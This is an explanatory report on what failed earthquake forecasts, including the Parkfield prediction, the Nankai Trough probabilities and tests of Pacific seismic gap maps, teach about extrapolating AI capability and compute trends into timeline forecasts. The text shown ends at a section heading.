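# What failed earthquake forecasts teach about forecasting AI timelines from trends

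## Two ways to forecast an event from past regularities

A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen in a defined place or field within a defined time, such as a 40 per cent chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake on a certain fault in the next ten years. Saying that a big one is coming is too vague to be a forecast, because nothing that happens could count against it.

When nobody can calculate an event from its causes, forecasters often extrapolate from a past regularity. Seismologists have done this with the intervals between large earthquakes on the same stretch of a fault. If the last few came about a century apart, the next should come about a century after the latest. Researchers who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) measure how fast AI systems improve, or how fast the computing power behind them increases, and work out when the growth will reach a level that matters.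 The earthquake forecasts have the longer record, because seismologists published large ones from the 1970s on and have since scored them, mostly with poor results. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count the lack of resolved forecasts among the weaknesses of AI forecasting. The comparison between the two fields is this report's own.

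### How strain builds up and lets go

The Earth's outer shell consists of large rigid plates that move past, under and away from one another, typically by a few centimetres a year. Most large earthquakes happen at the boundaries between plates. A fault is a fracture along which the rock on one side has moved relative to the rock on the other. The San Andreas Fault in California forms part of a plate boundary. Around much of the Pacific, the boundary is a subduction zone, where one plate slides beneath another.

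The plates keep moving, but friction locks the two faces of a fault together for long periods, so the rock on either side bends, or strains, and stores energy. *Faultline*, the Exploratorium science museum's guide to earthquakes, compares the rock to a stretched rubber band. When the force along the fault exceeds the friction, the faces slip within seconds or minutes, the bent rock springs back, and shaking spreads outwards.

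Seismologists state the size of an earthquake as its magnitude. They first estimate the seismic moment, M₀, which is the area that slipped, times the average distance it slipped, times the stiffness of the rock. With M₀ in newton metres, the magnitude is

M = ⅔ (log₁₀ M₀ − 9.05)

Magnitude is logarithmic, so adding one to it multiplies the moment by about 32. A magnitude 8 earthquake has 1,000 times the moment of a magnitude 6 earthquake.

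### The idea of the seismic gap

The American geologist G. K. Gilbert published *A Theory of the Earthquakes of the Great Basin* in a newspaper in 1883, and a scientific journal reprinted it in January 1884. He explained the mechanism by describing a heavy box that someone drags across a floor with a rope and windlass. The rope tightens until its pull overcomes the friction holding the box still. Sliding friction is weaker than starting friction, so the box then slides easily, far enough to slacken the rope. The box stops, and the tension starts to build again.

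Gilbert thought that the mountains of the Great Basin, in the western United States, rose in the same jerky way. A place that has just had a large earthquake "is thereby exempted for a long time", while a quiet place on an active fault is nearer to its next one. At Lone Pine in California, where falling walls had killed 21 people in 1872, the survivors had rebuilt in wood, and Gilbert therefore considered the precaution unnecessary. Near Salt Lake City he found a stretch of the Wasatch fault without the small fresh cliffs that a slip leaves, and concluded that strain had been collecting there for a very long time. He would not give a date for the next earthquake because he thought it "useless to ask when" until people had watched the mountains long enough to learn how fast they grew.

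The San Francisco earthquake of 1906 provided measurements of the strain itself. Surveys from before and after it, summarised in COMET's *The earthquake cycle*, showed an average slip of four to five metres along 450 kilometres of the San Andreas Fault. Points near the fault had moved much more than distant ones, as they would if bent rock had sprung straight. Reid used this evidence in *The California Earthquake of April 18, 1906* to set out the theory of elastic rebound, in which slow movement strains the rock until it gives way and the two sides spring back.

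Reid also proposed predicting earthquakes by measuring strain rather than counting years. A line of piers, a kilometre apart, would run across the fault, and surveyors would re-measure them from time to time. Once the ground had sheared by half a metre per kilometre, people should expect a strong shock. Since the strain behind the 1906 earthquake had probably taken a hundred years to accumulate, he thought the same stretch would not break again for a very long time.

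In 1965 the Soviet seismologist S. A. Fedotov proposed that stretches of the coast of Kamchatka, the Kuril Islands and north-eastern Japan that had not broken for some time were due for large earthquakes. *Characteristic earthquake model, 1884* (Kagan, Jackson and Geller, 2012) traces modern gap forecasts to him as well as to Gilbert and Reid. Plate tectonics then made the idea look natural. If two plates move past each other at a steady rate, every stretch of their boundary must slip by about the same total in the long run, so a quiet stretch that lags behind, called a seismic gap, has to catch up. *Seismic Gap Hypothesis* (Kagan and Jackson, 1991) defines the hypothesis as the claim that the hazard on certain faults or plate boundaries increases with the time since the last large earthquake. LibreTexts' textbook chapter *The Seismic Gap Theory* compares this to waiting for a bus, which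 becomes more likely to arrive the longer one waits, a comparison that holds if the bus runs to a timetable.

### Strain without a timetable

Rong, Jackson and Kagan (2003), in *Seismic gaps and earthquakes*, accept that earthquakes result from accumulated strain but challenge the claim that large ones recur at roughly regular intervals. They separate the two ideas because both are often attributed to Reid, and they note that he left out the prediction of regular recurrence when he restated his theory in 1911. There is little dispute about the role of strain. Jackson and Kagan (2011), in *Characteristic earthquakes and seismic gaps*, call the release of stored strain a "virtually unassailable principle".

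Steady plate motion alone does not make earthquakes regular, as an example with invented numbers shows. If plates move five centimetres a year past a fully locked fault that always gives way at the same level of strain and always slips five metres, an earthquake comes every hundred years. If the fault slips two metres one time and six metres the next, the waits that follow are 40 and 120 years. If stress from an earthquake on a neighbouring fault also shifts the breaking point, even a perfect record of the last slip no longer determines the date of the next earthquake. Rong and colleagues name several such complications on real faults: slip that happens without any earthquake, the influence of remote earthquakes, and the strain that frequent small ones release.

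Gilbert had come to doubt the timetable long before. *Earthquake Forecasts* (Gilbert, 1909), which he presented to American geographers, lists destructive California earthquakes separated by twelve intervals. These averaged nine years but ranged from one to 24, and the longest came just before one of only three years. For San Francisco alone, the last four intervals were 26, 3, 30 and 8 years. He still accepted the mechanism behind the timetable. A laboratory machine that builds up electric charge throws sparks at even intervals, and he thought a fault would be as regular if the rock were uniform and always slipped on the same plane. In a real district, with many faults in varied rock, each slip moves the greatest stress somewhere else, which hides the rhythm. He also withdrew the reassurance he had offered to places like Lone Pine. Of the sixteen American earthquakes he could classify, two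 were followed by further shocks at least as violent as the first.

In 2025, an earthquake of magnitude 8.8 to 8.9 struck Kamchatka, part of the coast that Fedotov studied. Okuwaki, Takagawa and Toda found in *Breaking the Cycle* that it broke nearly the same area as the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 1952, just 73 years earlier. Seismologists generally expect earthquakes near magnitude 9 to release slip that a plate boundary has stored up over centuries.

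Some evidence does favor regular recurrence. Later digging on the Wasatch fault gave geologists the interval that Gilbert lacked. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Utah Due for a Big Quake, Experts Warn*, the fault at Salt Lake City had last slipped about 1,283 years earlier, and the intervals between the four most recent prehistoric earthquakes ranged from 1,269 to 1,441 years. Calculations by Sykes and Menke, discussed in *Aperiodicity in one-way Markov cycles and repeat times of large earthquakes* (2011), likewise suggest that intervals on several faults vary less than they would by chance. Kagan and his co-authors grant that some sites look nearly periodic but question how much this proves. Four earthquakes make only three intervals, and a random process will sometimes produce a short run that looks regular. Dating errors can also make a record look more regular, because two earthquakes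 close together in time may be counted as one.

### Turning growth into a date

An AI timeline forecast gives the probability that AI reaches a milestone by some date. The milestone has to be defined, just as an earthquake forecast needs a magnitude, a place and a period, and the choice of definition can matter more than anything else. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A forecast can also refer either to when a system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, or to when it is in wide use or measurably affects the economy.

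Trend extrapolation fits a curve to measurements and reads future values off its continuation, whereas surveys collect opinions. Some trends track capability, such as scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. On a broad exam called MMLU, the best systems went from about 44 per cent in 2020 to over 86 per cent in 2024. Scores cannot pass 100 per cent, so a trend like this soon runs out. The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, has no such ceiling. It is how long people take to complete tasks that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent, and it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

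Other forecasts extrapolate compute, the computing power used to train a system. It has grown fourfold to sixfold a year for the leading systems since 2010. Forecasters often multiply it by the gains from better algorithms and call the product effective compute.

Exponential growth is hard to read on an ordinary graph. If a quantity starts at 1 and grows fivefold a year, it goes to 5, 25, 125 and 625, and the earlier points end up crowded near the bottom of the graph. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so every fivefold step has the same height and the points fall on a straight line that is easy to extend. Earthquake magnitude is also a logarithmic scale.

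The slope of the line determines the doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double at its present growth rate. A quantity that grows fourfold a year doubles every six months, and one that grows sixfold a year doubles about every 4.6 months. To find how long a quantity will take to reach a target, the forecaster counts the doublings needed and multiplies by the doubling time. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, which is five years at the slower rate and a little under four at the faster.

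This arithmetic is easy, but the forecaster must also assume that the trend will continue and that a certain level on it amounts to the milestone. Sarma and colleagues point out that extrapolation cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau, and measuring the trend cannot settle whether that level amounts to the milestone.

### What a forecast has to beat

A Poisson model is a model in which events occur at a constant average rate, whatever the time since the last one. Wrong-number phone calls behave roughly like this. Someone who gets one a month on average has no reason to expect one today merely because the last was long ago. If the rate is r, the probability of at least one event in a time t is

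p = 1 − e^(−rt)

If calls follow a Poisson model and average one a month, the chance of at least one in the coming month is 63 per cent, whether the last call came this morning or months ago. A Poisson model of earthquakes can give Japan a far higher rate than Britain, but in neither place does the chance of an earthquake rise with the time since the last one.

That makes it a useful null model, the simple forecast that a more elaborate one must beat. In a town where it rains one day in ten, a weather forecaster who is right 85 per cent of the time does worse than one who says "dry" every morning, who is right 90 per cent of the time. A null model need not be true. Rong and colleagues found that a Poisson null model outperformed the seismic gap forecasts for the Pacific, though they think that earthquakes cluster. For AI, a null model of no change would be too easy to beat, and a more demanding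 null model for testing an elaborate timeline model is the straight line on the logarithmic graph.

The comparison is fair only on events that nobody knew about when the forecast was made. A prospective test meets this condition by fixing the forecast in writing and then checking it against later events. Kagan and colleagues insist on it because hindsight gives forecasters so much freedom to fit their method to the past. Even a circle on a map has three adjustable numbers, two for its centre and one for its radius, and the mathematician John von Neumann remarked that with four he could fit an elephant. The kind of search that finds patterns in past earthquakes can usually find striking ones in completely random simulations too.

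In June 1906, after the San Francisco earthquake, the Japanese seismologist F. Omori suggested that the next large shock on the Pacific coast of the Americas might fall south of the equator, and one soon struck Valparaíso, Chile. He then forecast twenty to thirty quiet years for the coast from Alaska to Ecuador, but a destructive earthquake struck Mexico in 1907. Gilbert, who recorded both outcomes, welcomed the attempt: "Prediction and verification are the test of hypothesis". Two outcomes provide little evidence, however. Kagan and colleagues say a decisive test usually needs 15 to 20 events, and a single fault may take many centuries to produce that many. An AI milestone happens only once, so any test of the forecast before then has to use the intermediate values that the trend predicts.

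### Return and continuation

Recurrence models and trend extrapolation both turn a past regularity into a date, but they make different assumptions. In a recurrence model, the chance of an event depends on the time since the last one and the usual interval between them. The model assumes that each large earthquake returns the fault to roughly the state the previous one left it in. Trend extrapolation assumes that a quantity will keep moving to values it has never had before, without returning to an earlier state, and the milestone lies beyond all the data.

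The two methods also respond differently to a year in which the event fails to happen. In a recurrence model, a quiet year usually raises the chance of the event in the next year, while in a Poisson model it leaves that chance unchanged. In a trend extrapolation, the milestone is a year closer if the measured quantity kept growing at the fitted rate, but the forecast date moves later if growth stalled. At Parkfield in California, a 1985 forecast gave a 95 per cent probability of an earthquake before 1993, but the earthquake came in 2004. Each quiet year made the earthquake more imminent according to the model, but also gave more reason to doubt the model.

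## From the intervals between earthquakes to a probability

Parkfield is a tiny town on the San Andreas Fault in central California. To the north-west, the two sides of the fault creep past each other without large earthquakes. To the south-east, they are locked and have not broken since the Fort Tejon earthquake of 1857. The stretch in between, about 25 kilometres long, had earthquakes of about magnitude 6 in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. Bakun and Lindh (1985) concluded in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* that the next was due in 1988 and would almost certainly come before 1993.

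They treated the six as characteristic earthquakes, supposed typical large earthquakes that repeat on the same stretch of a fault with the same magnitude, rupture length and mechanism each time. Parkfield had some of the best evidence for such repeats. In both 1934 and 1966 the main shock began at the same point, broke the fault towards the south-east, and came 17 minutes after a foreshock of magnitude 5.1. Seismograms from Europe and the Americas also suggested that the 1922 earthquake had the same seismic moment as these two, to within 10 to 20 per cent. If large earthquakes on a fault are near copies of one another, a forecaster only has to work out when they will happen.

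### From dates to a probability

A recurrence forecast starts with a list of past events. *The occupation of a box as a toy model* (González, Gómez and Pacheco, 2005) lists the dates of the Parkfield earthquakes, including the one that ended the forecast.

| Earthquake | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|
| 9 January 1857 | – |
| 2 February 1881 | 24.1 |
| 3 March 1901 | 20.1 |
| 10 March 1922 | 21.0 |
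| 8 June 1934 | 12.2 |
| 28 June 1966 | 32.1 |
| 28 September 2004 | 38.3 |

The five intervals known in 1985 have a mean, μ, of 21.9 years and a standard deviation of 7.2 years. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives an aperiodicity, α, of 0.33. Aperiodicity is 0 for perfectly regular earthquakes and 1 for a Poisson model.

Five intervals are too few to show how often an interval of, say, 15 or 40 years should occur, so the forecaster fills in the rest with a standard curve. One common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the intervals follow a bell curve. The chance that an interval ends by time t is then

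F(t) = Φ((ln t − m) / s), with s² = ln(1 + α²) and m = ln μ − s²/2

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Another is the Brownian passage time distribution, which has a physical story behind it. Strain on the fault grows at a steady average rate with random ups and downs, and an earthquake happens when it first reaches a fixed limit. The probability density of the interval is

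f(t) = √(μ / (2πα²t³)) × exp(−(t − μ)² / (2μα²t))

and F(t) is the area under this curve up to t.

The forecaster also knows how long the fault has already been quiet, which rules out all the shorter intervals. If t is the number of years since the last earthquake and d is the length of the forecast window, the chance of an earthquake in the window is

P = [F(t + d) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

The denominator is the share of intervals longer than t, and the numerator is the share that end inside the window.

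At the start of 1985, 18.5 years had passed since the last Parkfield earthquake, and the window ran for eight more years, to the start of 1993. Under the lognormal distribution, 36 per cent of intervals end within 18.5 years and 78 per cent within 26.5 years. Of every hundred intervals, 64 last longer than 18.5 years and 42 of those 64 end in the next eight, so the probability of an earthquake in the window was about 65 per cent. The Brownian passage time distribution also gives about 65 per cent. The lognormal probability of an earthquake in the next eight years is about 0.1 per cent immediately after an earthquake and 32 per cent after ten quiet years. A Poisson model with the same mean gives 31 per cent regardless of the time since the last earthquake.

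The mean is uncertain by about three years either way. Shifting it by that much while keeping the aperiodicity the same changes the 1985 probability to 53 or 76 per cent.

Changing the distribution makes little difference at Parkfield. González and his co-authors fitted a much cruder model to all six intervals up to 2004. In their model, a ball drops into one of eleven cells at random about every nine months. A ball that lands in a full cell is lost, and the earthquake comes when every cell is full. This model fitted the intervals about as well as the standard distributions did, so we can't tell from the Parkfield dates which of them is right.

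The choice of model matters more after a very long wait. In the box model, the yearly chance of an earthquake rises and then levels off at 11 per cent. In a lognormal model, it rises and later falls. Sornette and Knopoff (1997), in *The Paradox of the expected Time until the Next Earthquake*, showed that in a lognormal model the expected remaining wait therefore shortens at first as time passes, but eventually lengthens. They also found that even in a Poisson model, someone who estimates the average interval from a limited number of intervals should expect a longer remaining wait as the quiet continues, because the long wait is evidence that the true average is longer than the estimate.

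### How Bakun and Lindh reached 95 per cent

Bakun and Lindh got their much higher probability from a straight line. They numbered the earthquakes from 1 to 6 and fitted a line to the dates, leaving out number 5, the earthquake of 1934. The line was

date = 1836.2 + 21.7 × number

and earthquake number 7 fell at 1988.0. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 5.2 years either side, which is where the limit of 1993 came from.

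The 1934 earthquake came about a decade early. Leaving it out made the others look extremely regular, because the 44 years from 1922 to 1966 are almost exactly two average intervals. Fitting the same line to all six earthquakes puts the next one at 1983, with a 95 per cent interval of about 17 years either side. That date had already passed when the forecast was made.

Bakun and Lindh had a physical argument for the omission. They first considered the time-predictable model, in which a larger slip leads to a longer wait. It did not fit, because the 1922 and 1934 earthquakes had similar slips but were followed by waits of 12 and 32 years. They then supposed that the fault accumulates about 2.8 centimetres of slip a year and releases 60 centimetres in each earthquake, so earthquakes come about 21 years apart. In this model, an earthquake must happen once stress reaches a fixed limit, but a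 strong foreshock can set one off sooner, so earthquakes can come early but not late. A magnitude 5.0 shock 55 hours before the 1934 earthquake might have set it off early. They admitted that they did not know why this had happened only in 1934.

In a note at the end of their paper, they called the significance of the 95 per cent interval "extremely limited", because they had only five points on the line and no good reason to assume that the errors followed a bell curve. A standard long-term analysis gave a 67 per cent probability of an earthquake by the spring of 1993, and a Poisson model gave 31 per cent. The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, which advises the US government, nevertheless endorsed the 95 per cent forecast. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*, it was the first earthquake prediction the council had approved.

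In *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council* (1991), the geophysicist James Savage objected that the forecast depended on an explanation made up to fit the 1934 earthquake. He wrote that a less contrived calculation would have given a probability of about 60 per cent for 1985 to 1993, give or take 20 points. That is close to the 65 per cent from all five intervals, so the special treatment of the 1934 earthquake accounts for most of the gap between 65 and 95 per cent.

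In *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (1993), Savage also found an error in the deadline. An interval of 5.2 years either side of 1988 leaves a 2.5 per cent chance of an earthquake before late 1982 and a 2.5 per cent chance of one after early 1993. By 1985 the early date had passed without an earthquake, so the whole 5 per cent belonged on the late side, which would have ended the 95 per cent window in October 1991. Savage added that even if an earthquake struck soon, simpler hypotheses would explain it better.

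### The earthquake that came late

An earthquake of magnitude 6 struck Parkfield on 28 September 2004, more than 16 years after the forecast date and 11 after the deadline. It broke roughly the expected stretch of fault, so the forecast had led scientists to put their instruments in the right place. Bakun and colleagues (2005), in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, note that nobody had measured a large earthquake so closely before.

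The 2004 earthquake was less like a repeat in its details. The 1922, 1934 and 1966 earthquakes broke from north-west to south-east, but CISN, the California Integrated Seismic Network, found that this one started at the south-eastern end and broke the other way. It had no foreshock. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, concluded that it did not match the forecast in character or timing.

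They also argued that the forecast was too vague to count as a proper prediction, and that an earthquake matching its general description was reasonably likely by chance. Kagan and colleagues found that the published descriptions agreed only that the earthquake would be on the San Andreas Fault, near Parkfield and about magnitude 6. Any earthquake of magnitude 5.5 to 7.5 that broke more than 20 kilometres of fault would arguably have matched at least one description. If one had happened in 1990, the forecast's supporters could have used very loose criteria to call the forecast a success.

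The past events were also poorly defined. Kagan and his co-authors point out that a Californian seismic network recorded only two of the six, and that the other four came from several kinds of catalogue without clear rules for inclusion. The 1857 entry refers to foreshocks of the Fort Tejon earthquake, and Bakun and Lindh themselves considered the details uncertain.

Kagan and colleagues also looked at every instrumentally recorded earthquake near Parkfield from 1967 to 2005. In most regions the number of earthquakes falls about tenfold with each one-unit increase in magnitude, a pattern known as the Gutenberg–Richter distribution. A fault that tended to produce earthquakes of one typical size should show a surplus at that size. They found no surplus at magnitude 6, and the 2004 earthquake fitted the ordinary pattern. But forty years is a short period for this test, since the characteristic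 model itself implies only about two magnitude 6 earthquakes in that time.

The earthquake's lateness is evidence against the recurrence model, but one interval is not conclusive. For a mean interval of 21.9 years, a Poisson model gives a 17 per cent chance of an interval of 38 years or more, and the lognormal and Brownian passage time distributions give about 3 per cent. No earthquake came between 1985 and 1993. The Poisson model gave that outcome a probability of 69 per cent, the standard analysis in Bakun and Lindh's note gave it 33 per cent, and the official forecast gave it 5 per cent.

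### How regular chance can look

A short random series can look regular by chance. If three earthquakes follow a Poisson model, the first of the two intervals between them is equally likely to take up any share of the total time. The longer interval is at most twice the shorter one when that share is between one third and two thirds, which happens one time in three.

The more intervals there are, the less likely they are to be similar by chance. The chance that the longest of three random intervals is at most twice the shortest is one in ten. For four intervals it is one in 35, and for five it is one in 126. Three dated earthquakes with similar gaps are therefore very weak evidence that a fault is regular, because they give only two intervals. Six give five intervals and are much stronger evidence.

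The timing of the Parkfield earthquakes may really be somewhat regular, even though the forecast failed. The longest of the five intervals known in 1985 was 2.6 times the shortest, and a Poisson model would produce a ratio that small only about 3 per cent of the time. Adding the late interval that ended in 2004 raises the ratio to 3.1, but the probability for six intervals is still only about 2 per cent. The mean becomes 24.6 years and the aperiodicity 0.38, well below the Poisson value of 1.

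But these percentages are right only if nobody picked the fault for its regularity, and Bakun and Lindh chose Parkfield partly because its record was so striking. If seismologists looked at fifty stretches of fault that all followed a Poisson model, they should expect to find one with five intervals as even as Parkfield's were in 1985, and they would probably write papers about that one. Kagan and colleagues accept arbitrarily chosen data as a source of hypotheses but not as a way to validate them, so they want tests on all the earthquakes within fixed limits of time, place and size.

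Dropping an earthquake that doesn't fit the pattern makes the problem worse. A forecaster who is allowed to set aside one earthquake in six, and count the gap around it as two intervals, can find a regular pattern in many more random series. The 95 per cent figure did not account for that flexibility.

### The case for counting the years

The best evidence for regular recurrence comes from longer records and from places where the intervals are hard to explain by luck. The three prehistoric intervals on the Wasatch fault at Salt Lake City are so similar in length that a Poisson model would produce intervals this similar only about one time in 280. That assumes the dates are right and nobody singled out the site for its regularity.

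Geologists work out when past earthquakes happened by digging a trench across a fault and dating the sediment layers above and below each break. Kagan and colleagues doubt this method for reasons beyond dating errors. Some earthquakes do not move the ground at the trench, and the layers do not reveal the magnitude, so nobody can check that the earthquakes were of one characteristic type. Kagan and colleagues also point to sites where the dates show no regular intervals.

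Governments still put elapsed time into their official forecasts. Japan's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion normally uses models in which the probability rises until the expected earthquake happens, according to its *Updating the Earthquake Probabilities of the Long-Term Evaluations* (2026). It uses a Poisson model mainly when nobody knows the date of the last earthquake. The Japan Trench broke in the magnitude 9 earthquake of 2011, and the average interval between such earthquakes there is 550 to 600 years, so the Headquarters gives another of that size almost no chance in the next 30 years. Kagan and colleagues consider this kind of reassurance false, because a large earthquake raises the chance of others nearby.

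The yearly updates can make a small change look large. In January 2026 Jiji Press reported, in *Megaquake Probability Off Nemuro Rises to around 90 Pct*, that the probability of a great earthquake off eastern Hokkaido within 30 years had risen from around 80 to around 90 per cent. The calculated value had risen only from 84 to 85 per cent, but the official rule rounds these to 80 and 90.

Recent official calculations in the United States use modified versions of the characteristic model, which allow for one stretch of fault affecting another and for uncertainty in the average interval. Jackson and Kagan see a drawback in this, because a model with more adjustable numbers is harder to prove wrong. It is still more honest to state the uncertainty in a forecast than to give a probability of 95 per cent based on five dates.

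### Two probabilities for the Nankai Trough

The Nankai Trough runs for about 700 kilometres off south-western Japan, where the Philippine Sea plate slides beneath the country. Written records of its great earthquakes go back to 684, and the most recent pair struck in 1944 and 1946. The official probability of another earthquake of magnitude 8 to 9 within 30 years rose steadily for years, reaching about 80 per cent in January 2025. In September 2025 the Headquarters' Earthquake Research Committee replaced this figure with two estimates, 60 to 90 per cent or more and 20 to 50 per cent.

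The lower range comes from the method the committee uses for most other offshore earthquakes. It uses only the dates of past earthquakes and applies the Brownian passage time distribution. The Headquarters' *Long-Term Evaluation of Seismic Activity along the Nankai Trough* (2025) uses the earthquakes since 1361, because the committee thinks the records miss none after that date. The committee counts the 1944 and 1946 earthquakes as one event, which leaves six events and five intervals averaging 117 years.

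The higher range also uses data from Murotsu, a port on the island of Shikoku that rises in each great earthquake. According to the Headquarters' summary of the evaluation, the port rose by about 1.8 metres in 1707, and the next earthquake came 147 years later. It rose by about 1.1 metres in 1854, and the next came after about 90 years. This fits the time-predictable model, which Bakun and Lindh had rejected for Parkfield. In 1946 the port rose by only about one metre, so by the same model the next wait should also be short. The old calculation put it at 88 years.

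The new slip-size dependent model combines the uplift with the Brownian passage time distribution. The committee ran each model 100,000 times with varying inputs and reported the range that covered 70 per cent of the results. The average interval is 96 years for the model with the uplift and 117 years for the one without.

That difference explains most of the gap. At the start of 2025, 79 years had passed since the last earthquake. With a mean interval of 117 years and an aperiodicity of 0.2, the conditional formula gives a probability of about 37 per cent for the next 30 years. With 96 years and 0.17, the values for the slip-size model, it gives about 77 per cent. A Poisson model with a mean of 117 years gives 23 per cent.

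| | Uplift and dates | Dates only |
|---|---|---|
| Average interval | 96 years | 117 years |
| Within 10 years | almost 0 to 40% | 0.07 to 9% |
| Within 30 years | 60 to 90% or more | 20 to 50% |
| Within 50 years | about 90% or more | 60 to 90% |

Only two completed intervals connect the uplift at Murotsu with the wait that followed, and the uplift figures for 1707 and 1854 each have a standard deviation of about half a metre. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, reports in *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025) that critics complained that the old forecast ignored these errors and asked whether a special model used only for the Nankai Trough was inflating its probability. Satake, in the Seismological Society of Japan's Monograph No. 8 (2026), recalls that the dates-only method already gave a lower figure in 2013, 6 to 30 per cent, depending on which past earthquakes it included. The committee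 put that range in its explanatory notes, while the main text gave only the 60 to 70 per cent from the time-predictable model.

The dates-only figure depends on a disputed event too. The 1605 earthquake caused little shaking but a large tsunami, and some researchers think it happened elsewhere. Leaving it out raises the mean interval from 117 to 146 years and makes the intervals more uneven, which lowers the 30-year probability in the same formula from 37 to about 20 per cent. It also weakens the evidence that the earthquakes recur regularly, because a Poisson model would produce four intervals as even as the remaining ones about one time in 21, compared with about one time in 500 for the five intervals that include 1605.

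The committee no longer believes that a characteristic earthquake repeats along the trough. The part of the trough that ruptures has varied widely, and geological deposits suggest that earthquakes as large as that of 1707 come only every 300 to 600 years. But the committee still assumes that the trough as a whole produces a great earthquake every 100 to 200 years, so its calculation still depends on the time since the last one.

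It found no scientific grounds for preferring either model, and it published both. Both probabilities fall in its highest danger category, which starts at 26 per cent within 30 years. It advises officials who need a number to stress the higher one, on the principle of acting when in doubt. JST's article warns against merging the two into a range of 20 to 90 per cent, because they come from separate calculations.

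Whether or not an earthquake comes within the 30 years, the outcome will do little to settle which central figure is better, 77 per cent or 37 per cent. An earthquake is about twice as likely under the higher figure, and the absence of one is a little under three times as likely under the lower. A stronger test has to score forecasts for many stretches of plate boundary at once.

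## How the seismic gap forecasts were tested

The Pacific rim has enough plate boundary to test the seismic gap hypothesis. One stretch may go a century without a large earthquake, but the whole rim had more than 40 of magnitude 7 or above in about ten years from 1979. Two forecasts based on the hypothesis each divided the rim into roughly a hundred zones.

### A coloured map and a table of probabilities

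McCann, Nishenko, Sykes and Krause published the earlier forecast in 1979 as a map of 125 zones. They used the time since the last large earthquake to colour 17 zones red for the highest potential, 34 orange, and 36 green for the lowest. They marked the other 38 separately because those zones had a poor record of past earthquakes or an unusual kind of plate motion.

The map ranks the zones but gives no probabilities. A red zone should break sooner than a green one, but the map doesn't show whether it is 10 per cent or ten times more likely to break. Rong and colleagues also found many of the forecast's assumptions and limits too ambiguous for outsiders to decide which earthquakes counted.

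Ten years later Nishenko, one of the four, supplied the missing numbers in *Circum-Pacific Seismic Potential 1989-1999* (1989). It listed each zone's boundaries, the magnitude of its expected earthquake, and the probability of that earthquake within 5, 10 and 20 years from the start of 1989. The journal version, *Circum-Pacific seismic potential* (1991), covers 96 zones. The expected earthquake had a probability of at least 50 per cent within 10 years in 11 of them, and within 20 years in 30.

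He estimated the average interval between earthquakes in each zone from historical earthquakes, from geological dating, or by dividing the slip in the last earthquake by the speed of the plates. In the Fox Islands of Alaska, the fault slipped about 2.4 metres in 1957 and the plates move about 8 centimetres a year, so the next earthquake should come about 30 years later. He gave that zone a 44 per cent chance of a large earthquake in ten years.

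The probabilities come from a lognormal distribution and the conditional formula used for Parkfield. Nishenko and a colleague had compared intervals on many faults and concluded that the standard deviation of their logarithms was about 0.215 everywhere. Nishenko added a second term for the uncertainty in the average interval:

σ² = 0.215² + σ_B²

where σ_B shrinks as the number of known intervals grows. The five Parkfield intervals known at the time had an aperiodicity of 0.33, so 0.215 made the fault more regular than its own record did. Parkfield came top of his list, at 93 per cent for 1989 to 1999.

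Nishenko's forecast was more testable than the map because it gave each zone a magnitude, a period and a probability. The sum of the probabilities is the number of zones expected to have their earthquake. Nishenko also pointed out that many zones around the Pacific have intervals of only 20 to 60 years between earthquakes, so seismologists could check the forecast fairly quickly.

### Twenty years of the coloured map

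Kagan and Jackson tested the map in 1991 and rejected the idea that a long quiet period raises the hazard, because the recently active zones had been more dangerous. Rong and colleagues repeated the test with earthquakes from June 1978 to December 1998. They converted the printed map to digital coordinates and used a computer to assign each shallow earthquake to a zone by its epicentre, the point on the surface above where the rupture starts. This put eleven earthquakes in different zones from those Kagan and Jackson had chosen by eye, so the zone counts depend a little on how the borders are read.

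The first earthquake in a zone that is large enough to count "fills" it. Magnitudes differ between catalogues, so Rong and colleagues used three lists and averaged the counts.

| | Red | Orange | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of zones | 17 | 34 | 36 |
| Average area, thousand km² | 127 | 107 | 105 |
| Share filled, magnitude 7.0 and above | 28% | 52% | 44% |
| Earthquakes per zone, magnitude 7.0 and above | 0.39 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
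| Share filled, magnitude 7.5 and above | 10% | 23% | 26% |

The red zones ranked last on every earthquake count in the table, even though they were the largest on average and so had the most area where an earthquake could occur.

To turn this into a test, Rong and colleagues had to invent the ratio that the map leaves out. About 48 per cent of the orange and green zones had filled. If red zones were 1.5 times as likely to fill, each had a 72 per cent chance, and about 12 of the 17 should have filled. Only four or five did, depending on the catalogue. The chance of five or fewer is

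P = Σ C(17, i) × 0.72^i × 0.28^(17−i), for i from 0 to 5

which is 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 3,000. If red zones were twice as likely to fill, it is 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The conclusion does not depend much on the invented ratio. If red zones were only 1.2 times as likely to fill as the others, five or fewer would fill about 2 per cent of the time. If all zones were equally likely to fill, this would happen about 10 per cent of the time, which is why Rong and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that colour makes no difference to whether a zone fills.

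They also counted every earthquake instead of only the first in each zone. At magnitude 7.0, the red zones had a lower rate than the orange or green ones, with 99.6 per cent confidence. This figure is probably too high, because the calculation treats every earthquake as independent. One orange zone in the Philippines accounts for 12 of the 40 earthquakes that one catalogue puts in orange zones. Two of these 12 came on the same day in 1992 and three within two weeks in 1995. The count of filled zones avoids this problem, so it is more reliable evidence.

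The red zones may have been quieter because some stretches of plate boundary have large earthquakes less often than others. Stretches where large earthquakes are rare spend more of their time looking overdue, so picking the places that have been quiet longest tends to select them.

### The reply of 1993

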